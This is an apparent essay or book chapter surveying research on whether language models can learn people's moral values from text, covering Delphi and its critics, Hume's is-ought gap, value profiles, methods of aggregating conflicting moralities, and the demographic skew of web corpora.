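Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared statements and choices as ways of informing an AI system. Their 267 American participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They had at least a minute to write, could look back at their choices, and might earn a bonus that depended on the agent's decisions. Afterward they made 13 similar new choices. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, was given only a participant's earlier choices, and another was given only the written instructions.

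The agent given past choices predicted 74% of new choices correctly, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough for an agent to match the accuracy of the one given instructions. If the two options were equally likely to be right and errors were symmetric, accuracies of 74% and 71% would correspond to about 0.17 and 0.13 bits of information per choice. Both figures probably overstate what the agents learned about each person, because some lotteries were so lopsided that almost everyone would pick the same option.

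A further test by Ellis and Huang complicates this apparent support for revealed preference. They put an AI in the participants' position and had it write the instructions. Agents that followed the AI's instructions did about as well as agents that saw all 13 choices. Ordinary language could therefore express the preferences well enough, but the participants had trouble finding the words. When a participant's own instructions resembled the AI's, agents did almost as well with those instructions as with the participant's choices.

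This is only partly good news for a pretraining corpus, because people wrote most of it without a helper to study their choices and put them into words, so it will often contain the vaguer version. The loss was largest for participants whose choices shifted in ways that violate standard theory. For instance, someone might choose a certain prize over a larger prize that is only likely, but prefer the larger one when both are made less likely by the same factor. These people were hard to predict from their choices and even harder from their instructions.

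Individual results also differed widely from the average. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and there was no difference for the remaining quarter. Few seemed to know which group they were in. When Ellis and Huang let them pick the agent that would act for them, they chose the more accurate one only about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

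## Can a reader of text tell what people approve of from what they merely describe?

Even sincere writers describe many things they don't approve of. Murder mysteries, for example, are not evidence that people approve of murder. A reader has to work out whether a writer is reporting an act, approving of it, condemning it, quoting someone, joking or telling a story. Working out what is right is a separate problem. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from statements with "is" to statements with "ought" without explaining the step. Even a model that knew what every writer approved of could not determine what is right from those facts alone.

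### One theft in four texts

Suppose a man takes $200 from an old woman's purse. Four writers might mention it like this:

| Text | Sentence | Writer's attitude | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime report | "A man, 34, took $200 from a woman's purse on Friday, police said." | Unstated | Neutral verb, named source |
| Novel | "Tom slid the notes from her purse. She would forgive him. She always did." | Unclear, since the excuse is Tom's | Third person, access to a character's thoughts |
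| Sermon | "And which of us has never had a hand in the widow's purse?" | Condemns it | A question meant to make listeners feel guilty |
| Boast | "200 bucks out of grandma's purse and she STILL made me lunch lol" | Approves, or pretends to | First person, capitals, "lol" |

None of these sentences contains "good", "bad", "right" or "wrong", so a search for moral words would miss all four. Words of praise can also express condemnation, as when someone writes "What a hero, robbing pensioners" about a thief.

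Next-token prediction rewards a model for picking up these cues. The preacher will probably go on to talk about repentance, the boaster's friends will laugh or tell him off, and the reporter will give the date of the court hearing. The reward is weaker when the writer's attitude never shows, as when a novelist lets Tom prosper for 300 pages and leaves readers to judge him.

Delphi, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained to judge everyday acts, sometimes misread what people approve of. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it rated telling someone to "break a leg" as rude, although English speakers say this to wish a performer luck. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but accepted torturing one "if others don't see it", and it accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". The paper observes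 that harmless phrases that usually accompany good acts could reverse its judgment of a terrible one. Delphi was a fairly small model by current standards, so these examples are poor evidence of how often today's models make such mistakes.

Recognizing disapproval is also easier than recognizing what kind it is. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out that the answer to "should I do my homework?" depends on whether the person is asking about desires, goals or rules, and that only the question about rules could be an ethical one. They criticize Delphi for mixing these up. It labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", and it output "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are pregnant and for drinking coffee if you are Mormon.

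In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately included social conventions because some psychologists see no coherent line between conventions and morals. That is a reasonable defense for verdicts about funeral dress, but an allergy is neither a convention nor a moral matter. The problem may not be specific to Delphi. As described earlier, Liga and colleagues found that the same components of a model mattered whether it was judging acts to be wrong, unwise or rude.

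### Words that describe and judge at once

Many words both describe and judge. Philosophers call these words, such as "cruel", "selfish", "tactful" and "courageous", thick. They call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin, because they describe almost nothing about what an act was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that thick words have become important in debates about whether facts and values are separate, because applying one seems to involve both evaluation and description.

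Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "cruel" can be separated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* divides their views into reductive and non-reductive ones. On a reductive view, "cruel" might mean roughly "deliberately causes suffering, and is bad for that reason". A reader could then learn only the descriptive part and use it to identify cruel acts without disapproving of them.

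John McDowell's disentangling argument challenges the idea that a word like "cruel" can be separated into a neutral description and a judgment. There may be no neutral description that fits all cruel acts and nothing else. A physiotherapist may deliberately cause pain without being cruel, while a girl who asks a classmate to step out of a group photo may be very cruel without touching her. Someone who had learned only a neutral definition would not know whether to call an unfamiliar act cruel. McDowell thought that judging new cases requires understanding what people who use the word care about.

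Philippa Foot used thick words to argue against the gap between "is" and "ought". Calling someone rude is a criticism. But if a man has caused offense by showing a lack of respect, nobody who understands the word can accept those facts and deny that he was rude. So facts alone seem able to establish a criticism. A common reply is that a person can recognize how a word applies without accepting the judgment it carries. An atheist may know which jokes believers would call blasphemous without thinking any worse of those jokes.

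Thick words mostly make it easier for a reader to tell what people approve of. A tenant who calls a landlord "stingy" in a review both describes his behavior and criticizes it, whereas calling him "bad" only criticizes. Readers still need context, since people also praise a "wicked" guitar solo and a "sinful" chocolate cake. If McDowell is right about thick words, a model that applies "cruel" correctly to unfamiliar cases has probably learned something about what people care about. If the reductive view is right, it may have learned only a pattern of behavior that people happen to dislike. On either view the model could, like the atheist, use the word correctly without sharing the attitude.

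### Rights people have and rights they should have

One experiment comes close to testing whether models separate facts from ideals. Jiang and colleagues took 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and paired each with 213 groups, including women, refugees and people from Norway. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They also reworded every statement as an ideal, so that this one became "poor people should have the right to own property". They counted any answer that denied a group a right as a failure.

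Delphi failed on 1.3% of the factual statements and 0.2% of the ideal ones. For groups defined by social and economic status, such as homeless people, the rates were 6.07% and 1.21%.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same test to their four base models and the corresponding chat models. The average failure rate was 11.97% for base models and 9.85% for chat models. When the researchers elicited the base models' answers with ICM, which needs no human labels, the base models' average failure rate fell to 4.1%. Failure rates were lower for the ideal wording across all models. The researchers conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias.

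However, some answers scored as failures on the factual wording may describe the world accurately. One statement is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. This is false if "have the right" means that their government lets them leave, but many people would call it true if it means that they are entitled to. The Universal Declaration uses the present tense in this second sense. Jiang and colleagues said they had designed the factual wording to give a picture of current realities, but they treated every disagreement as evidence of bias.

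Seven of the 38 factual statements assert that a group suffers some abuse, for example that its members "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", rather than that it has a right. The expected answer to these is False, but the example is plainly true of some refugees, so a well-informed model could fail by agreeing.

These seven statements also make the two wordings hard to compare. The ideal versions say that people should not suffer the abuse, so the expected answer changes from False to True, as it is for the other 31. A model that always answered True would get 7 of the 38 factual statements (18%) wrong and none of the ideal ones. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a tendency to answer True.

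ICM's low failure rate is similarly ambiguous. The method favors labels that predict one another, and the simplest pattern is that every group has every right. That pattern matches the Universal Declaration, but it could make the answers less accurate if the question is about the rights groups actually have today.

Current law doesn't explain all of Delphi's failures. Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy people and beautiful people, who rarely lose rights for those traits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention privilege except to criticize it, which would be a form of reporting bias. Delphi also denied some rights to homeless people and people from North Korea, even when the statement was worded with "should" and so wasn't about current law.

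A cleaner test would use cases where the facts are clear and differ from what people think is right. Swiss women could not vote in national elections in 1960, and nearly everyone now thinks they should have been able to. If a model labeled "Swiss women could vote in national elections in 1960" false and "Swiss women should have been able to vote in national elections in 1960" true, and did the same over many such pairs, it would be separating what happened from what people think should have happened.

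### Delphi and its critics

Delphi also led to a public dispute about Hume's problem. Its makers started with a language model and trained it first on questions about common sense, then on Norm Bank, the collection of 1.7 million crowd judgments that Alizadeh and colleagues later used. Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of new examples. It reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, so it had probably learned much of what it needed before it saw the crowd's judgments.

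Jiang and colleagues say their aim is descriptive. In their example, "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive statement, while "abandoning babies is bad" is a prescriptive one. They took their approach from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for patterns in them. They also warn that philosophers use "normative" for how people ought to behave, while social scientists also use it for what most people do. In the second sense, smoking indoors was once normative. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of 92 papers on morality in language technology, found that most neither define their terms clearly nor follow philosophers' definitions.

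Delphi's own answers were prescriptive. Visitors to its website typed in an act and got a verdict such as "It's wrong", with no mention of who thought so. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi was initially billed as a "moral machine". A disclaimer appeared within days, after visitors had found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that issues such judgments is normative whatever its makers intend. They noticed that Delphi's makers had marked some of its answers as "approximately correct", including advice against drinking coffee while pregnant, a question on which medical experts disagree. In a purely descriptive study, the makers would have checked only whether the answer matched what the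 crowd thought. Talat and colleagues added in their 2022 paper that if the goal was to describe people's moral views, Delphi's makers should have compared their method with established ones such as surveys and behavioral experiments.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that one can report moral opinions without promoting them. The World Values Survey, for example, has published the views of thousands of people by country since 1981. Moving from "most people think this" to "everyone should abide by it" would take further arguments, which they did not offer. They also rejected the claim that conflicting judgments can't lead to consistent principles, since moral philosophers routinely start from inconsistent intuitions and revise them. In their 2025 paper, they describe Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the judgments of participants in the United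 States, most of them educated and white, and write that it "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on people's daily decisions.

The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey report names the population and gives percentages, so readers can see they are free to disagree with the majority. Delphi gave a single verdict without naming a population. If it had answered that about 90% of American crowdworkers would call an act wrong, the objection would be much weaker, because that claim is true or false regardless of what anyone ought to do.

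Labeling the verdicts more carefully would not help once another program acts on them. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to help a second model write stories by picking the next sentence that Delphi rated most acceptable. The crowd's opinion worked as a rule there because the researchers had decided to use it that way.

Jiang and colleagues also judged Delphi by standards that did not come from its crowd. An accurate model of a prejudiced population should reproduce the prejudice, but this counts as failure on the human-rights test. They acknowledge that their standards were prescriptive and that the Universal Declaration excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They later collected new crowd judgments on about 78,000 questions that visitors had asked, most of them about race, gender and other social identities. A version trained with these judgments failed on 0.7% of the factual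 statements, about half the earlier rate. The new judgments still came from crowdworkers, but the researchers' own view of justice had guided their choice of questions.

### Which values Hume's point affects

Hume's point leaves most of what text can tell us about values untouched. In the earlier example, a woman moves her father into a care home against his wishes. Each sense of "values" raises a different question about her:

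| Sense of "values" | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | Do people think she did wrong? | Facts about people's opinions |
| Personal preferences | How much does her father want to stay at home? | Facts about him |
| Social norms | Would the neighbors think badly of her? | Facts about the community |
| Reflective ideals | What would people conclude after careful thought? | Facts about a process that nobody has finished |
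| What is right | Did she do wrong, whatever anyone thinks? | Facts plus at least one moral premise |

Answering the first three questions doesn't require getting from "is" to "ought". It is less clear whether the fourth does, because answering it requires deciding what counts as careful thought. If a man changes his mind about his duties after a week with a charismatic preacher, one observer may say that he has reflected and another that he has fallen under the preacher's influence. Choosing between these descriptions involves a view about how people ought to reason.

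Hume's point applies fully to the fifth question. Text contains many sentences with "ought" in them, so a reader can find moral premises there. But if an abolitionist wrote "no one ought to own another person", that is a fact about the abolitionist, and it doesn't by itself justify the reader in adopting the sentence as a premise.

People's opinions could still be evidence of what is right, if there are moral truths and people are somewhat good at recognizing them. Jiang and colleagues mention this possibility and compare it to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is often close. Talat and colleagues had already rejected this kind of comparison in their 2021 paper. They argued that averaging people's guesses worked in a contest to guess an ox's weight because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, and that moral questions don't have answers of that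 kind.

Averaging also has a limit that applies even if moral truths exist. Suppose that n people guess a quantity, that all their guesses share a bias b, and that individual errors with variance σ² come on top, independent of one another. The expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n.

Averaging more guesses reduces random error but not the bias the guesses share. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. Adding more opinions from those places would only give a more precise estimate of the prejudice. We can measure the bias in guesses of an ox's weight by weighing the ox. There is no agreed way to measure what is morally right, so nobody can say how many bits the web contains about it, though one can estimate how many it contains about what people believe.

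Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, suggests that humans have an "ethical compass" that lets them break with a harmful culture, and that developers of language models don't explicitly try to build one. He leaves open whether one could emerge anyway. Text records many such breaks, including the arguments abolitionists used against the majority view of their time. A model can learn those arguments and predict whom they would persuade. Whether the arguments were good is a moral question. Their later success doesn't prove that they were, since bad arguments have also won majorities.

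Hume's problem comes up again when someone decides how an AI system should use what it has learned. An engineer who has the system follow the majority view assumes that the majority ought to prevail, and one who has it defer to each user assumes that users ought to get their way. Either instruction can be stated in one sentence, but we can't tell which is right by counting the opinions in a corpus.

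## What does a corpus full of conflicting moralities specify?

Many of the moral opinions in a corpus contradict one another. Some writers say that society must help a terminally ill person who wants to die, and others say that it should severely punish anyone who gives that help. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* points out that both sides have plenty of arguments. One side cares more about people's freedom to decide about their own deaths, and the other cares more about the sacred value of human life. A reader can still learn from these contradictory opinions by keeping track of who holds which view.

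### A predictor does not have to average

Suppose that 70% of the people who write about an act approve of it and 30% condemn it. A reader who knows only these shares is uncertain about the next writer's verdict by

H(0.3) = 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) + 0.7 log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits.

If the verdict depends entirely on which group the writer belongs to, learning the group removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. A reader who identifies writers from each group correctly 90% of the time gains about 0.46 bits.

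Next-token prediction rewards a model for inferring which group a writer belongs to. Suppose 70% of writers approve of an act and 30% condemn it, and a post about the act opens with a phrase that condemners use seven times as often as approvers. The odds of approval fall from 70:30 to 70:210, so a good predictor lowers the probability of approval from 70% to 25% before the writer gives a verdict.

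*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and type O believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and the text never named the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model produced, 31% fitted a type-A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O, close to the equal shares in the data. A probe of the model's internal activity partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

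Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment with real text, in which other researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative. Forcing that neuron to its highest or lowest value made the model write praise or complaints.

The encyclopedia is an easy case, because real people don't fall into three types and aren't always consistent. Still, it shows that a corpus can contradict itself and remain informative about each person who wrote it. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect the model itself to hold a belief about any given statement, since the beliefs belong to the writers it is modeling. The same seems true of moral views. The figure "70% approve" describes the population accurately, but neither group holds that view, since nobody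 in the example thinks the act is 70% acceptable. A base model that sampled its verdicts in those proportions would approve of the act in some samples and condemn it in others.

### Base models as mixtures of people

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply a similar account to current base models. They write the probability that someone will say u after the text c as

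p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

where z stands for everything about the speaker that the text does not state, including beliefs, goals and emotions. The model averages over possible speakers only to the extent that the text leaves open who is speaking.

To test this, Kang and colleagues had base models and their post-trained versions continue real conversations, eight times each, and compared the continuations with what people had written next. They used MAUVE, a measure that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of chatbot conversations, and post-trained models scored substantially lower. But MAUVE compares replies on every subject, so a high score doesn't show that a model has the right mix of moral views. All the conversations were in English, and they don't establish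 which groups of people the mixture over-represents.

A short label fits many people in the mixture, so if a researcher asks for a speaker with a few listed traits, two runs may produce people who differ in everything else. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because both people fit the label. To specify one person, they recommend giving the model a long life story or a sample of the person's own conversation.

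Labels such as "conservative" can also bring in stereotypes. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* compared Americans' own answers to a morality questionnaire with the answers they thought a typical liberal or conservative would give. People were right about the direction of the differences but exaggerated their size. If they also exaggerate when they write about their opponents, the corpus contains caricatures alongside sincere views, and a model asked to answer as a typical conservative might answer as the caricature would.

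The mixture account also assumes that people who hold each morality wrote some of the corpus. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) explicitly makes a similar assumption in its formal model of a corpus, where every possible set of beliefs has some chance of belonging to a contributor. A community that writes nothing online would appear in the corpus only through outsiders' descriptions.

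### How much a description of someone's values explains

In the 70/30 example, knowing a writer's group was enough to predict their judgment with certainty. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a description of a real person's values reveals about that person's judgments. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of each person's ratings and wrote a "value profile", a list of values and beliefs that might explain them. The researchers trained a second model to predict ratings from these profiles and tested it on people who were not in its training data. For comparison, they trained other versions on demographic details, the person's own earlier ratings, or no information about the person.

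The table shows the uncertainty that remained when the model knew only the question, and the share of that uncertainty that each kind of information removed.

| What people rated | Uncertainty per rating (bits) | Value profile | Demographics | Earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 1.42 | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 0.82 | 11% | under 1% | 14% |
| Toxicity of conversations | 0.96 | 11% | under 1% | 16% |
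| Morality of acts | 1.23 | 34% | not available | 36% |

A value profile therefore supplied about 0.17 of the 1.42 bits on a political question. Demographics did as well on those questions only because they included party and ideology. The 34% for moral acts is less impressive than it looks, because the "raters" in that dataset are single values, rights or duties, not people. For example, the model gave a 92% chance that refusing a vaccine is moral when the profile stressed individual liberty, and a 94% chance that it is immoral when the profile stressed the collective good.

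Some of the unexplained variation is probably inconsistency, since people may rate the same comment differently on different days. Some may come from beliefs about facts, or from values that Gemini could not infer from a handful of ratings. The experiment can't separate these causes.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the raters into groups that shared a profile. On political questions, two profiles, one for a mostly liberal group and one for an almost entirely conservative group, preserved more than half of the information in people's own earlier ratings. Eight profiles did about as well as a separate profile for each person. On the moral dataset, two profiles preserved none of the information and eight preserved only 23%. A few shared profiles can apparently summarize what individual profiles reveal about Americans' political opinions, but not about the much wider range of moral considerations.

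### Moral conflict inside a model

If the corpus contains several moralities, a model trained on it might settle on one or represent the conflict between them. Reblitz-Richardson looked for signs of this in the OLMo base models described earlier, where probes for six moral foundations found distinct but partly aligned directions. The study used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, a new probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral sentences.

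The two foundations in a dilemma contributed almost equally to the direction that each probe found, with an average split of 49 to 51. The one clear exception was fairness against sanctity, where sanctity dominated. A model that always put care above authority might represent dilemmas between them mainly in terms of care. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension rather than a judgment that already resolves it.

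This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The probes learned to recognize dilemmas, not to predict verdicts, so a model with firm verdicts might have produced the same balance. The two foundations also explained only about 12% of each dilemma direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Most of the rest probably reflects features of the conflict or the storytelling style of the dilemmas, but it could also include a verdict. A better test would be to look for a direction that predicts which side the model takes when it continues the story.

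### Do people disagree about values or about facts?

Two people may both want to protect dying patients from pressure, yet disagree about whether an assisted dying law would create that pressure. They share a moral concern but make different predictions, and evidence could show which is right. If most moral disagreements were like this, the corpus would contain fewer conflicting moralities than it appears to.

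Practical Ethics' *What Fuels the Fighting* discusses the journalist Robert Wright's claim that the world's gravest conflicts are about disputed facts, not values. Another Practical Ethics post points out that two people can agree on every empirical fact about a case and still disagree about whether an act is wrong. Some disputes, such as whether a fetus is a person, fit neither description, and people's values may shape how they frame the facts.

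Some recent research seems to favor Wright's side. *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026) describes 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants. Both liberals and conservatives thought it was more immoral to harm targets they saw as more vulnerable. But liberals saw immigrants, racial minorities and the environment as much more vulnerable than CEOs or religious symbols, while conservatives saw them all as about equally vulnerable. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, concludes that people's underlying values are not very different.

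But who counts as vulnerable is only partly a factual question. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier manuscript on the same research by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, describes harm as perceived rather than objectively present or absent. Crime statistics can show how often immigrants are attacked, but no statistic can show whether burning a Bible harms anything. A person who says it doesn't may not value what a believer values. All of the manuscript's participants lived in the United States, and most of its samples were not nationally representative.

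Research on taxes points more toward values. In the representative surveys of Americans reported in economist Stefanie Stantcheva's *Understanding Tax Policy*, Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about some facts: 52% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats thought that higher taxes on high incomes would hurt the economy. But support for income and estate taxes was most closely related to views about fairness and the benefits of redistribution, and less closely to beliefs about efficiency. Experiments with instructional videos confirmed the pattern.

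Tax preferences still vary with beliefs about how the economy works. The Loop's *To understand the politics of taxation* reports on attitudes in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Denmark. People who strongly believed that one person's economic gain need not be another's loss wanted the smallest gap between the tax rates of high and low earners. This is a correlation, so people may also adopt economic beliefs that suit the taxes they favor.

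None of this research gives a percentage for moral disagreement as a whole, and the figure evidently varies by topic. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes both the depth of moral disagreement and its best explanation as disputed. People often share the relevant concerns but rank them differently. *Spanning our differences* attributes this view to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that moral disagreements are often about how much weight to give each moral foundation. Text can record all the concerns and the arguments for them without establishing the correct weights.

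### Agreement on everyday cases

One reply to the whole objection is that people agree about most of what they do, and that reporting bias makes controversies look more common than they are. When 97% of people share a view, knowing which kind of writer is speaking provides at most 0.19 bits of information, compared with 0.88 in the 70/30 case. As described earlier, even annotators in another country gave mostly the same answers on clear cases, although countries differ more on other questions.

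People's agreement about familiar cases is a good guide for an assistant that books appointments and answers letters. It is a weaker guide to new situations, because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose one man condemns theft because God forbids it, and another because it hurts the victim. They will agree about nearly every theft in the newspaper, but they may disagree about a hungry woman who takes bread that a warehouse was about to throw away. Their agreement on old cases doesn't determine how either man should judge a case nobody has discussed yet, or how a model trained on their writing should handle it.

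### Choosing a morality or combining several

A corpus could describe every group's morality, and even the size of each group, without establishing which morality an AI system should follow. In practice, developers make this choice when they decide whose ratings to use in post-training, and reward models may introduce leanings of their own. There are at least five general ways to choose.

**Follow the majority.** The Marquis de Condorcet gave a famous argument for majority rule in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, a large majority is almost certainly right. Prejudices that people share break the assumption of independence. Majority opinion can also be incoherent even when every individual is consistent. Suppose that three people think doctors may help a patient to die only if patients have a right to choose death and doctors have a duty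 to respect that choice:

| | Patients have the right | Doctors have the duty | Doctors may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A system that learned the most popular answer to each question would have a morality that none of the three holds.

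One approach is to keep to the moral core that people share. John Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus," in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Goya-Tocchetto similarly sees the common concern for vulnerable people as a starting point for debates on divisive issues. But a shared core may not settle the questions where people most need an answer. For example, liberals and conservatives can agree to protect the vulnerable and still disagree about who counts as vulnerable.

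An assistant could follow each user's own values. Sorensen and colleagues see some advantages in this approach. People could read and correct a written profile of their values, and it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse than by groups they did not choose to join. But many decisions affect people other than the user. For example, an assistant that adopts a landlord's view of tenants may serve him perfectly while treating them badly.

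**Vote or bargain.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by AI systems negotiate the standards those systems follow. However, the result depends on the procedure. Imagine that people rank three laws on assisted dying:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Any adult may ask for it | Terminal illness only | Ban |
| 35% | Ban | Terminal illness only | Any adult may ask for it |
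| 25% | Terminal illness only | Ban | Any adult may ask for it |

If only first choices count, the most permissive law wins with 40%. A runoff between the two leading options produces a ban, by 60% to 40%. If voters compare the options two at a time, the law limited to terminal illness beats each of the others. The rankings are the same in all three cases, so even a corpus that recorded them perfectly would not determine the outcome. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable. Bargaining can account for how strongly people feel, but it favors whoever would lose least if the talks failed.

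**One approach is to ask what people would think after reflection.** Rawls defended a version of this for individuals, and Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent machine, mentioned earlier, extends it to humanity. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a modest first step, in which people read a profile inferred from their own judgments and decide whether they endorse the values in it. The main difficulty is that careful people may never agree. The web contains many thoughtful accounts by people who lost or found religious faith after years of study.

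## Whose values, and which period's, does web text over-represent?

Any way of combining moralities, whether by majority, bargaining or reflection, needs a fair record of who believes what. Web text doesn't provide one, because it heavily over-represents very active users, some countries, better-educated people and the last few decades.

### Who writes the web

Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar figures and sets them beside each language's share of the world's speakers:

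| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

*M-GATE* (2026) warns that language-identification software probably undercounts Arabic substantially because of its dialects and script. The undercount would have to be sixfold to explain the whole gap.

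A page's web address gives a rough idea of its region. In 2026 about 45% of the pages that Common Crawl collected had addresses ending in .com or .net, which people in any region can use. Another 29.7% had European endings such as .de or .fr, 8.9% had Asian ones, 3.0% South American and 0.6% African. Addresses ending in .org made up 5.5%, and those of American universities and government bodies made up little more than 1%. These shares depend partly on how the crawler chooses pages. European endings rose from 4.7% in 2015 to 28.6% in 2020, which is too fast to reflect a change in who was writing.

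Governments publish a large part of the text in some small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 6.8% of Khmer pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus, come from state media, compared with 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. A model that learned about Turkmen opinion from Turkmen text would therefore learn a good deal about what governments want people to think.

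Developers also discard much of what they crawl. A filter that selects for pages resembling encyclopedia articles or textbooks tends to remove slang, dialect and clumsy writing, along with some of the few pages written by people with little schooling.

Other people write nothing online. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, cite figures from 2020 and 2021 that put internet access at 98% in Northern Europe and 29% in Africa. Access has probably grown since then, but money, literacy, disability and housing also affect who contributes. Thousands of languages have hardly any text online. The most common resource in *ABAQUS* (2026), an index covering 8,168 languages, is a grammar, which explains how people form sentences but not what they value. *ABAQUS* lists grammars for 36.3% of the languages and dictionaries, the next most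 common resource, for 35.7%.

### A small share can still be a lot of text

A large corpus can contain a lot about a culture even if little of the corpus is in that culture's language. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, accounts for about 0.009% of pages in Common Crawl, according to *M-GATE*. If its share of tokens were the same, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would hold about 1.4 billion tokens of Khmer, which would take roughly eight years to read day and night. That should be more than enough to learn how Cambodians expect children to treat their parents.

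Text in a widely used language also describes smaller cultures. Johnson and colleagues mention the Australian suspicion of "tall poppies", the Japanese saying that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down, and the American saying that the squeaky wheel gets the grease. Someone who reads only English can learn all three expressions and the attitudes behind them, though sometimes only from outsiders.

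A community's share of the text has more influence on a model's default predictions, the ones it makes when nothing indicates who is speaking. Suppose a community wrote 0.1% of a corpus. The odds that an unknown writer belongs to it are 1 to 999. If a post opens with a phrase that members use 100 times as often as other people, the odds rise to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, and a good predictor will still predict an outsider's opinion. If members use the phrase 10,000 times as often, the probability is about 91%. The corpus contains the community's views in both cases, but a model needs a strong clue to predict them. Identifying this community takes about 10 bits of information (log₂(1000)), compared with 1.3 bits for a community that wrote 40% of the text.

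The amount of text can also be misleading if very few people wrote it. A thousand articles from one newspaper may show its editor's opinions in detail without showing much about how many people share them. In *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles, the volume in five small languages was 10,000 to a million times lower than in the largest ones. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a language, and in others none.

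### Why more of the same text does not help

Suppose that 60% of the adults in a country approve of arranged marriage, but only 40% of the adults who write online do. A random sample of 1,000 of these writers would give an estimate of about 40%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A sample of a million would reduce the standard error to 0.05 points, but the estimate would still be 20 points too low. As described earlier, averaging cannot remove this kind of shared bias.

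For this purpose, a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults, including those who never go online, would be more useful than the whole web, because it would give a figure near 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

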